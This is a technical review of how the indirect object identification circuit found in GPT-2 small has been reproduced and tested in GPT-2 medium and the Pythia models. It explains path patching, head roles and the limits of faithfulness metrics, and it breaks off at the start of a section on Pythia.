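# Reproducing the indirect object identification circuit across model families, scales and training checkpoints

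## The task, the original circuit and path patching

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a sentence-completion task that researchers use to study how language models work internally. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary", the name that appears once, rather than "John", which appears twice. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this. They identified a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another. They sorted these 26 heads into seven classes and worked out which classes feed into which.

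The IOI circuit describes a single small model. If models trained on similar text learn the same circuits, a hypothesis known as universality, careful work on one model carries over to the rest; otherwise, each model has to be analyzed separately. Researchers also still use the circuit to test new methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for automated circuit searches, compares the results of six search algorithms with the published head roles, and *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) scores its own grouping of GPT-2 small's heads against the circuit's 26 heads.

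### The task and its score

Four positions in the sentence have fixed names:

When Mary (IO) and John (S1) went to the store, John (S2) gave a drink to (END)

IO is the indirect object, which is the correct answer. S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject, the repeated name. END is the last position, where the model makes its prediction. S1+1, the position just after S1 (here "went"), matters later.

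Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates of this kind, filled with 100 English first names and 20 common words for places and objects. Each name or word is a single token, the unit of text that the model processes. Every template has an ABBA version, in which the IO comes first, as above, and a BABA version, in which the example would begin "When John and Mary". If all the prompts were ABBA, a model that always favoured the first name would appear to solve the task.

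The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, then exponentiates and normalises the scores to get probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the repeated name, both at END. A difference of *d* makes the IO name *e* to the power *d* times as probable as the repeated name. GPT-2 small's average difference is 3.56, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35, and the model gives the IO name the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts.

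Both figures compare two names and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. The average probability of the right name is only 0.49, because other continuations ("the", "a", "his") are also likely. This probably explains why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on the same task: it may count a prompt as a failure when any other token is the most likely. The choice of prompts also changes the numbers a little. With 16 names and a single template, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives a logit difference of 3.73 and a preference for the right name on every prompt in its sample. How another model compares with GPT-2 small therefore depends on the score and the prompts used.

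### Attention heads and the residual stream

GPT-2 small is a transformer that keeps a vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream, at every token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position in the text, and twelve layers add to it in turn. Each layer has twelve attention heads and one MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at END and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, to get the logits. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the heads because the IOI task requires moving information between positions, and only heads do that.

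A head computes a query at the position where it will write, and a key and a value at each position it can attend to. The match between query and key determines how much attention each position gets, and the head copies over a mixture of the values, weighted by attention. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one by changing the later head's query or keys, which affect where it attends, or its values, which affect what information it copies.

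Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so a logit can be split into contributions from each component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the final residual stream as a sum of component outputs, *r* = Σ *C*ᵢ. If the normalisation is treated as fixed, the logit of a token *t* is *w*ₜ · *r* plus a constant, where *w*ₜ is the row of the unembedding for that token. The term *w*ₜ · *C*ᵢ is the direct effect of component *i*. A head with almost no direct effect can still matter a great deal because later heads depend on it.

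### Path patching, step by step

Activation patching is a simple way to test a component. It replaces the component's output with its output on another prompt and checks how the answer changes. This measures the component's combined effect through every route. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for this study, isolates one connection, from a sender head to a receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of another head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits.

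Path patching needs a second prompt that keeps the sentence structure but removes the task. Wang and colleagues used the same templates with three different names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kevin gave a drink to", and called these prompts the ABC distribution. No name repeats, so there is no right answer, but the sentence still needs a name to complete it.

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
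2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender the output it had on the ABC prompt and hold every other head at its output from the original prompt. Let the MLPs and the normalisation steps recompute.
3. Record the input that reaches the receiver under these conditions.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the recorded input in place at the receiver, and let everything after the receiver recompute freely.
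5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model, and average over many pairs of prompts (Wang and colleagues used more than 200).

In this example, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero) is the sender and the logits are the receiver. On the original prompt, the head attends from END to "Mary", and its output at END raises the logit of "Mary". The ABC prompt has no Mary, so the head's output there relates to Alice, Tom and Kevin. Path patching puts that output into the original run, keeps the other 143 heads' original outputs, and recomputes the MLPs from layer 9 upward. If the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" then fell from 3.5 to 2.8 (invented numbers), the direct path from 9.9 to the logits would contribute 0.7, a fifth of the total. If the difference rose instead, the head's direct effect would be to make "Mary", the right answer, less likely relative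 to "John". Step 4 adds nothing here because nothing comes after the logits, but it matters when the receiver is another head.

Path patching freezes the other heads so that the sender's change cannot reach the receiver through a third head. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that does not freeze the other components, and states that the resulting score "does not establish direct communication between the two heads". Such a variant can show that one head depends on another, but not that the two are directly connected in a circuit.

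*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) later turned the technique into a general test of hypotheses about which paths matter. A researcher specifies the paths that are supposed to matter, feeds all other paths the input from a different prompt, and measures how much the output changes. Dividing this change by the change measured under the hypothesis that no path matters gives the share of the behaviour left unexplained.

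### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards, starting with the logits as receiver. They found a handful of late heads with large effects, some raising the logit difference and some lowering it. They then used the queries of the heads that raised it as the receiver and found four earlier heads that affect those queries. Using the values of those four as receiver, they found another group, and using the keys of some heads in that group, they found the earliest heads in the circuit.

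| Role | Heads | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1, attending to S1 | Records at S1+1 which token came before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2, attending to S1 | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2, attending to S1+1 | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END, attending to S2 | Steers the name movers away from the repeated name |
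| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END, attending to IO | Copies the name and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END, attending to a name | Lowers the logit of that name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10; 10.2, 11.9; 11.2; 9.7 | END, mostly attending to names | Takes over when the name movers are out |

The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. On their own, the name movers would attend to either name. The S-inhibition heads put on average about half of their attention from END on S2. They change the name movers' queries so that S1 gets less attention and IO gets more. When Wang and colleagues patched all four S-inhibition heads at once, the name movers' attention shifted back towards S1.

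The S-inhibition heads pass on the identity of the repeated name (the token signal) and the place where it first occurred (the position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with their output on altered sentences that inverted one or both signals. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals intact, 1.77 with only the token signal inverted, −0.99 with only the position signal inverted, and −3.16 with both inverted. A negative value means the model preferred the wrong name. The logit difference is well approximated by 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the token signal, where each signal is +1 when intact and −1 when inverted, so position has more than twice the effect of identity. The position signal seems to encode relative position, the distance from S2 back to S1, because adding text before the sentence left the logit difference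 unchanged.

The position signal comes from the heads that act at S2. The duplicate token heads attend directly to S1, while the induction heads get the same information indirectly. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head promotes B. It relies on a previous token head, which records at B that the preceding token was A. At the second A, the induction head uses that record to attend to B and copy it. In the IOI circuit, B is "went", but the S-inhibition heads use the information about position rather than the copied token. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode this information.

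"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested some of the heads' roles outside the task, on repeated sequences of random tokens. Of all 144 heads, 2.2 and 4.11 scored highest for attending to the previous token, 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to duplicate tokens. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less distinct attention patterns and act mainly on the keys of the S-inhibition heads. These tests are useful for reproduction because anyone can run them on any model. But a high induction score doesn't fully describe what a head does. In a two-layer transformer, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that the textbook description of induction explained only 28% of what the induction heads contributed, and a first round of refinements raised that to 49%.

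Oddly, the two negative name movers hurt the circuit's performance. Disabling both raises its logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07. Later work explains most of their behaviour as copy suppression, in which a head makes a word less likely if it already appears in the text and earlier layers are about to predict it. *ObserverBench* (2026) describes the two heads as suppressing the competing name, but that would make them helpful, which conflicts with the knock-out result.

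### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found the eight backup heads by accident. To check that they hadn't missed other copies of the name movers, they knocked out all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The negative name movers became less negative, and head 10.7, one of them, now increased the logit difference. They classed as "backup name movers" the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary.

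The backup name mover heads do not all behave the same way. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers even before the knock-out. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to S1 and promotes the wrong name, while head 9.7 attends to S2 and lowers that name's logit.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same compensation, now usually called self-repair, in language models trained without dropout. This counts against Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout caused it by disabling random parts of the network during training, which might reward spare capacity. Rushing and Nanda then measured self-repair on ordinary text across several model families, including the Pythia models described below. They define it as the change in the logit when a head is disabled, minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5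 to the right token's logit and disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. They found that self-repair was widespread but partial, and varied greatly from one token to the next. Possibly 30% of it came from the final normalisation step alone, which rescales whatever is left in the stream.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and dispute that any component switches on after a failure. They varied the strength λ of an upstream signal in steps from +1 (untouched) to −1 (fully replaced by its opposite) and measured a downstream component's contribution at each step. The contribution followed a straight line, *E*(λ) = own + γλ, where "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal. If the component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. When γ is negative, the component already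 counteracts the signal before any intervention, and removing the signal only ends that counteraction. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect followed such a line, all with a negative slope.

If that is right, "backup" describes what a head does in one particular knock-out experiment, and is not the same kind of role as "name mover". A study of another model that skips this experiment will find no backup heads, and one that uses a different kind of knock-out may classify different heads as backups.

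### How well the circuit held up

Wang and colleagues set three tests for their list of heads. All three rely on knocking heads out, which means replacing a head's output with its average over ABC prompts. The results are sensitive to which prompts are used for the average. In an early version they averaged over IOI prompts, and knocking out the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to have little effect, because the average still contained the information that some name was repeated, though not which one.

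The first test, faithfulness, measures how much of the model's performance remains after every head outside the circuit is knocked out. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance. The MLPs stay on throughout the test, and knocking out the first one alone reverses the sign of the logit difference. The circuit therefore describes what the heads do but leaves the MLPs between them unexplained.

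Faithfulness is a weak test by itself. Wang and colleagues also tested a 13-head circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the heads with less distinct roles. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than their proposed circuit, because the effects of the omitted helpful and harmful heads roughly cancel.

Completeness is more demanding than faithfulness. It requires that removing any set of heads *K* from both the circuit and the full model leaves them with similar scores, so |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small, where *F* is the average logit difference, *C* the circuit and *M* the model. "Interpretability in the Wild" reports that this gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases, which added heads to *K* one at a time, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.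 (The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.) These sets mix heads from several classes, and nobody has found a neat interpretation of them. The circuit is therefore incomplete by the paper's own criterion. It did better on minimality, which requires each head to make a difference in at least some setting, although for a few backup heads the difference was barely above 1% of the model's score.

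If the model relies on detecting the duplicated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23.4% of the time. The figure was 0.4% when the extra mention was of John instead. They admit that one could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

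The main numbers agree across versions of *Interpretability in the Wild*, except for the number of heads in the circuit. Wang and colleagues count 28 in the abstract of the 2022 workshop version and in the abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that published the paper in 2023. The text of the paper has 26, which matches the heads it lists. The 28 is most likely left over from a draft.

The 87% figure depends on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit again and varied the details. The score fell when they replaced outputs with those from a single ABC prompt instead of an average, and when they disabled heads at every position rather than leaving them on at the positions the circuit specifies. It rose when they cut connections rather than whole heads. With the right positions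 specified as well, the median went well above 100%, meaning that the circuit scored higher than the full model. This is awkward because a circuit is a claim about connections, and this version of the test fits that claim best. Scores varied enormously between single prompts and were higher for BABA prompts than for ABBA prompts. Averaging the percentage over prompts also gave a much higher figure than Wang and colleagues' method, which takes the percentage of the averages.

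Variengien, one of the original team, later ran a stricter test that replaces the input to every path outside the circuit. About half of the logit difference remained, again with very large variation between prompts. Comparing another model's faithfulness score with the original 87% is therefore not very informative unless both were measured with the same kind of knock-out. These results don't show that the head roles are wrong.

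### The Pythia models

GPT-2 small was released without checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Researchers need checkpoints to study when a circuit forms, and most have used Pythia's. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), working with the research group EleutherAI, trained models of eight sizes on the Pile, a public collection of English text. All eight were trained on the same data in the same order. They also trained a second set of eight, with the suffix "deduped", on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed.

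| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |

Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Every training step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. A model has therefore seen about 1.1 billion tokens by step 512, 2.1 billion by step 1,000, 21 billion by step 10,000 and 300 billion by the last step. No checkpoints were saved between steps 512 and 1,000, so an event in that interval cannot be dated more precisely.

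According to *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), the Pythia suite has since expanded to include models as small as 14 million parameters and nine more training runs from other random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's starting weights. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) runs all Pythia models at 32-bit precision because of a known problem with the 16-bit format used in training.

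Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, and the same width, but a different architecture. Pythia encodes positions by rotating queries and keys, whereas GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream before the first layer. In each Pythia layer, the heads and the MLP process the same input in parallel, whereas in GPT-2 the MLP comes after the heads and can use their output. Because much of the IOI circuit depends on positional information, the same solution was not guaranteed to be available to Pythia.

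### What a reproduction can show

"The circuit is there in model X" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim of reproduction is that the model shows the same behaviour, a positive logit difference on both ABBA and BABA prompts. This is easy to measure but is not evidence about the mechanism. A second claim is that the model has heads with the same roles, such as heads that attend from END to the IO and promote it, and heads that attend from S2 to S1. Attention patterns and direct effects on the logits can support this claim.

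Knowing what each head does does not establish how the heads are connected. Induction heads are useful for many kinds of text, so a model may well have them for reasons unrelated to IOI, and finding one does not show that it feeds an S-inhibition head. Testing for that connection requires patching the path between the two heads and measuring the change in logit difference. Many studies do not do this, because patching every pair of heads takes much more work than ranking heads one by one. The last claim is that the roles and connections appear at the same point in training, and testing it requires repeating one of the other measurements at many checkpoints. Two models could have the same finished circuit but have formed it in a different order.

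One of these claims can hold while another fails, even within one family of models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found some late heads that did not attend to the two names.

None of the four comparisons can match heads by number. The heads in a layer work in parallel and the model adds up their outputs, so swapping heads 6 and 9 of a layer, along with all their weights, changes only the labels. Which head becomes a name mover depends on the random starting weights. Head 9.9 is a name mover in GPT-2 small, but that is no reason to expect head 9.9 of Pythia-160M to be one. Models of different shapes may not even have the same head numbers. Pythia-1B has only eight heads per layer, so it has no head 9.9. Layer numbers carry a little more information, because a head can only use what earlier layers have written, and name movers that rely on S-inhibition heads must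 therefore be in later layers than those heads. Researchers have to identify the heads of each new model by what they do, and can then compare their order and relative depth.

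## Path patching repeated by hand on GPT-2 medium

GPT-2 medium, the second smallest of the four GPT-2 models OpenAI released, has about 350 million parameters and 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in all. It was trained on the same web pages as GPT-2 small and uses the same tokenizer. Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of it in 2022, using path patching from its heads to the logits. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads had a large direct effect. But not all of these heads attended to the IO and S names, which suggested that they were doing something more complex than moving names. Wang and colleagues left the question for later work.

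Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium back from the logits. They needed the circuit to test whether a model uses the same heads for different tasks, and they chose the larger model because GPT-2 small was too weak at their second task. They concluded that all the components of the original circuit are active in GPT-2 medium, with minor differences. They have good evidence for most of the head roles, but not enough to show that every component is active.

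### Three rounds of patching

Merullo and colleagues used 1,000 IOI prompts, and GPT-2 medium gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on every one. They then worked backwards as in the original study, patching one head at a time and letting the MLPs recompute.

1. With the logits as receiver, they found a large group of name movers, including 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. These heads attend to the IO name, and the more attention they pay to it, the more they raise its logit. One other head, 19.1, had a large effect by lowering a name.
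2. With the queries of the name movers as receiver, they found three S-inhibition heads. They tried several subsets of the name movers, and the choice made no noticeable difference.
3. With the values of the S-inhibition heads as receiver, they found duplicate token and induction heads. They also ran the standard test on repeated sequences of random tokens, and the heads that mattered most in this round scored high on it.

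| Role | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | None named |
| Duplicate token and induction | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0; 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Several, including 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 12.3, 13.4 and either 13.13 or 13.14 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 and others |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 (lower the right name) | 19.1 (lowers the repeated name) |
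| Backup name mover | Eight heads | None named |

The latest version of the paper still numbers the third S-inhibition head inconsistently, as 13.14 in the account of the patching and 13.13 in the attention plots and the later intervention. The plots and the intervention both required picking out a specific head, so 13.13 is more likely to be right, but anyone repeating the work should test both.

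The roles come in the same order as in GPT-2 small. This is weaker evidence of a shared circuit than it looks, because a head can only affect later layers, so patching backwards from the logits was bound to lead to earlier and earlier heads. What the heads do is better evidence, because the method did not guarantee that the heads feeding the S-inhibition heads would detect repeated tokens.

Two of the original seven roles, the backup heads and the previous token heads, are missing from the table's last column. Merullo and colleagues report no knock-out of the name movers on the IOI task, so they had no way to find backup heads. The previous token heads are probably missing because of the prompts.

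### What the changed prompt removes

Path patching needs a second prompt, for which Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names. Merullo and colleagues illustrate their method with a smaller change, making the other name the subject of the last clause. For example, if the person giving the drink changes from John to Mary, the right answer becomes "John".

| | Three unrelated names | Swapped name |
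|---|---|---|
| Names in the sentence | All new | The same two |
| Repeated name | None | The other one |
| Right answer | None | The other name |
| Model's state before S2 | Different | Identical |

The three-name prompt has no repeated name for a duplicate token head to detect, so patching in the head's output from that prompt removes the signal. The swapped prompt still repeats a name but changes which name repeats and where it first occurs, so patching in the head's output from that prompt sends later heads a wrong signal. If a head registered only that some name had occurred twice, and not which one, its output would be much the same on the original and swapped prompts, and patching from the swapped prompt would miss the head.

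The choice of replacement prompt also changes effect sizes. Suppose a name mover adds 1 to the logit difference. With three unrelated names, its replacement output favours neither Mary nor John, so the logit difference falls by about 1. With the swapped prompt, its replacement output favours John, so the logit difference falls by closer to 2. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that replacing the S-inhibition heads' token signal with that of an unrelated name lowered the logit difference by 1.10, while inverting the signal lowered it by 1.78. A head's percentage effect in GPT-2 medium is therefore not directly comparable with a percentage from the original study.

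The last row of the table probably explains the missing previous token heads. A head's output in GPT-2 can't depend on later words, and the two versions of the sentence are identical until S2, so every head's output before S2 is identical too. A previous token head affects this circuit through its output at S1+1, which comes before S2, so patching it there replaces that output with an exact copy. If Merullo and colleagues used swapped names throughout, they could not have found these heads even with a fourth round of patching. GPT-2 medium presumably has them, since its induction heads need some way to find the token after S1, but the experiment doesn't test this.

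### Head 19.1

The clearest difference between the two models is in the heads that lower a name's logit. In GPT-2 small, the two negative name movers mostly lower the logit of the correct name. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found one active head of this kind, 19.1, which attends from END to S2 and helps the model answer correctly by lowering the logit of the repeated name. It had the largest direct effect on the logit difference of all 384 heads.

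Head 19.1 also depends on mostly different heads from those that guide the name movers. When Merullo and colleagues used its queries as the receiver, the strongest effects came from 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9. They saw no obvious pattern in what 16.0 and 18.2 attend to. They say only that 18.9 tends to attend to colour words, an observation that must come from their other task, since the IOI prompts offer no choice of colours. So the model has a second route to the answer, and the earlier steps of that route are still unexplained.

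Backup head 9.7 in GPT-2 small is a minor precedent, since it also attends to S2 and lowers that name's logit. The next section covers a suppression head in Pythia-160M that also helps with the task.

Part of 19.1's importance comes from how the task is scored. Lowering the logit of "John" by 1 changes the logit difference as much as raising the logit of "Mary" by 1. But if "John" is already unlikely, lowering its logit further barely raises the probability of "Mary", which still competes with words like "the" and "a". 19.1 would probably rank lower under a score based on the probability of the right name.

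Merullo and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have room to separate what its name movers attend to from what its negative head attends to. They may be right, but they compared one small model with one medium model, and the difference could just as well come from the random starting weights. Independently trained GPT-2 runs, discussed later, test this better. It is also unclear whether head 19.1 explains the odd heads in the preliminary study. It attends to one name rather than both, which may be part of what Wang and colleagues saw, but they did not list those heads.

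### The same heads on another task

Merullo and colleagues then studied a task called Colored Objects. The prompt describes three items, such as a green cup, a black ball and a red pen, and asks for the colour of one of them. A solved example comes first to show that the answer should be a colour. On 1,000 such prompts, GPT-2 medium always chose one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

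Merullo and colleagues used path patching on this task and found a circuit that partly matches the one for indirect object identification. Duplicate token and induction heads still detect that the object in the question has appeared before, and name movers such as 15.14 and 16.15 still copy the answer, which is now a colour instead of a name. But "content gatherer" heads, mainly 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, replace the S-inhibition heads. They attend from the last position to the object in the question and direct the movers towards the right colour. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the relevant words of the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing.

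They report that 25 of 32 heads, or 78%, belong to both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. The 32 seem to be all the heads in at least one of the circuits. Four are only in the IOI circuit (the three S-inhibition heads and 19.1), and three are only in the Colored Objects circuit (the content gatherers). If so, the IOI circuit has 29 heads, and 86% of them are also in the Colored Objects circuit.

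Both percentages depend on a threshold, because path patching gives every head a score and the scores don't divide neatly into heads that belong to the circuit and heads that don't. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads in each round, which they judged to be the strictest cut that still included the heads with known roles in both tasks. A head that ranks seventh for IOI and ninth for Colored Objects would count as a difference between the circuits if the cut fell after the eighth head, but as shared if it fell after the tenth. Looser cuts also bring in weak heads whose ranks may be mostly noise. Even the 2% rule is hard to apply from the description alone, because 2% of the model's 384 heads is about eight, and three rounds of eight give at most 24 heads, too few for a circuit of 28 or 29.

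For comparison, Merullo and colleagues analysed two tasks that they expected to be less similar. One is to give a plausible end year for a war from its start year, and the other is to name a country's capital. Only 3 of the 18 components in the year circuit and 4 of the 16 in the capitals circuit also belonged to the IOI circuit. These figures overstate the contrast, because nine components in each circuit are MLPs, which the IOI analysis never considered as candidates. Among attention heads alone, the overlaps are 3 of 9 and 4 of 7. The count of three for the year circuit also leaves out head 14.14, which is one of the main IOI name movers elsewhere in the same paper.

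More recent work gives another reason not to rely on overlap. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used automated methods to extract circuits for six tasks, including IOI, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. At the level of whole heads and MLPs, circuits for unrelated tasks shared most of their components. Under one of the two methods, disabling another task's circuit hurt accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points. The shared components were mostly MLPs, so this doesn't directly weaken evidence from a count of heads. But in the one model they examined closely, the few attention heads that all the tasks used had general-purpose roles, so two tasks can share many heads without sharing a mechanism.

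### Repairing the second task

Changing one part of the circuit and checking for the predicted effect on another is a better test of how the parts are connected. On Colored Objects, the S-inhibition heads are active but not useful. They spread their attention over all the colours, including the answer to the solved example, and patching them improves the logit difference by 1% to 3%. Head 19.1 is nearly inactive, with most of its attention on the first token of the prompt. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these heads worked as they do in IOI, making them attend to the wrong answers would lead the model to avoid those answers.

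They forced four heads (12.3, 13.4, 13.13 and 19.1) to split their attention from the last position equally between the two wrong colours, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| 19.1 only | 78.1% |
| The three S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The full intervention introduced no new mistakes, but it is not a practical way to improve the model, since the experimenters had to know the wrong answers to make the heads attend to them. The result for the three S-inhibition heads matters most as a test of the circuit, because these heads are supposed to work through the name movers. Head 19.1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so its success provides little evidence about connections between heads.

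The name movers changed as predicted. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Across all the unaltered heads, those with a larger original effect on the logits tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.69). Merullo and colleagues measured the changes in the movers with all four heads altered, but head 19.1 cannot have affected the movers in layers 14 to 19, because its output reaches only later layers.

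Head 12.3 also directly lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. Merullo and colleagues found this effect too small to explain the gain in accuracy, and it would not explain why the movers' attention shifted. The intervention leaves open whether the signal reaches the movers through another head, but for IOI, path patching had already tested the direct connection to the movers' queries. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that this connection is real, and much stronger evidence than the 78% figure.

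Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model fails to use this link by itself because information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the S-inhibition heads. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13, and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

The role labels are less well supported. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested whether heads with the same published label are interchangeable. For each pair of heads, they swapped the weights that control where a head attends and, separately, the weights that control what it writes, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If two heads do the same job, the swap should change little. They summarised the results in a score from −1 to 1, which is positive when heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

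The published groups for 27 heads of GPT-2 medium's Colored Objects circuit scored 0.02, compared with −0.28 for random groups of the same heads and 0.21 for the original IOI groups in GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 medium labels are therefore much better than chance, but the groups barely separate. This may be partly because the groups are broad. Duplicate token and induction heads form a single group, and the movers range from layer 10 to layer 21, so a swap can put a head's weights at a depth where the input is quite different. Haklay and colleagues also list 16.0 as a mover for Colored Objects. In IOI, 16.0 is one of the heads that guide 19.1, but Merullo and colleagues could not tell what it was doing there.

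### GPT-2 large and XL

No one seems to have done a full path-patching analysis of IOI in GPT-2 large or GPT-2 XL, the two biggest models in the family. Merullo and colleagues ran only the first round, from the heads to the logits, on both IOI and Colored Objects, and compared the ten most important heads for each task. In GPT-2 large, five heads were on both lists, and all five were name movers. In GPT-2 XL, the two lists had no heads in common.

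The overlap in function was greater than these counts suggest. Merullo and colleagues found that four of GPT-2 XL's ten IOI heads acted as name movers on both IOI and Colored Objects, and one as a negative name mover. They think larger models have more alternative paths, so different tasks can use different heads of the same type. The threshold also matters here, because ten heads are a smaller share of a larger model.

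GPT-2 large and XL both have name movers, but a first round of patching cannot show what guides them. Without the second and third rounds, it is unknown whether either model has S-inhibition heads, or whether duplicate token heads feed them. Research with newer tools has not answered these questions. *CircuitKIT*, from July 2026, still uses GPT-2 small to validate its search algorithms on IOI, partly because it is the only size at which all six algorithms fit comfortably in memory.

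### The value of one sibling model

The IOI circuit is unlikely to be an accident of one set of weights. GPT-2 medium, which has different starting weights and more than twice as many heads as GPT-2 small, has the same main roles. Patching also shows two of the same connections between them, from duplicate token and induction heads to S-inhibition heads, and from S-inhibition heads to name movers. The list of roles is not fixed, however, since the strongest head in GPT-2 medium does something that only a minor head does in GPT-2 small.

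The two models are too similar to show how widely the circuit occurs outside GPT-2. They share an architecture, tokenizer and training text, any of which might explain why both learned it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires models that differ in these respects, such as the Pythia models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) found that types of components can recur across Pythia models of different sizes. Analyzing one finished model also cannot show when in training the heads took on their roles.

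Merullo and colleagues also did not measure how complete their IOI circuit is. They report no faithfulness score to compare with the 87% for GPT-2 small, a figure that has its own problems. Each round of path patching ranks the heads that matter most to a chosen receiver, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's performance would survive if only those heads were left on. This is a practical concern in GPT-2 medium because the head that matters most to the logits takes its input from three heads outside the main circuit, and nobody has explained what two of them do.

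## The circuit in fully trained Pythia models

The Pythia models differ from GPT-2 in architecture, tokenizer and training text, so finding the same head roles in them would show that the circuit isn't specific to GPT-2. Tigges et al. looked for these roles in 2024 as part of a study of how circuits change during training. They first worked out the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M, then measured how well the same description fits the larger models.

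They tested models from 70M to 12B parameters on the task. By the end of training, all except Pythia-70M reached about the same logit difference. They left Pythia-70M out of the analysis of head roles because it does not learn the task and so has no mechanism to compare. They also left out Pythia-6.9B and 12B because the analysis would have taken too much compute for the eight GPUs they used over two months. Their claims about the mechanism therefore cover models from 160M to 2.8B parameters.

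### An automated search and a manual analysis

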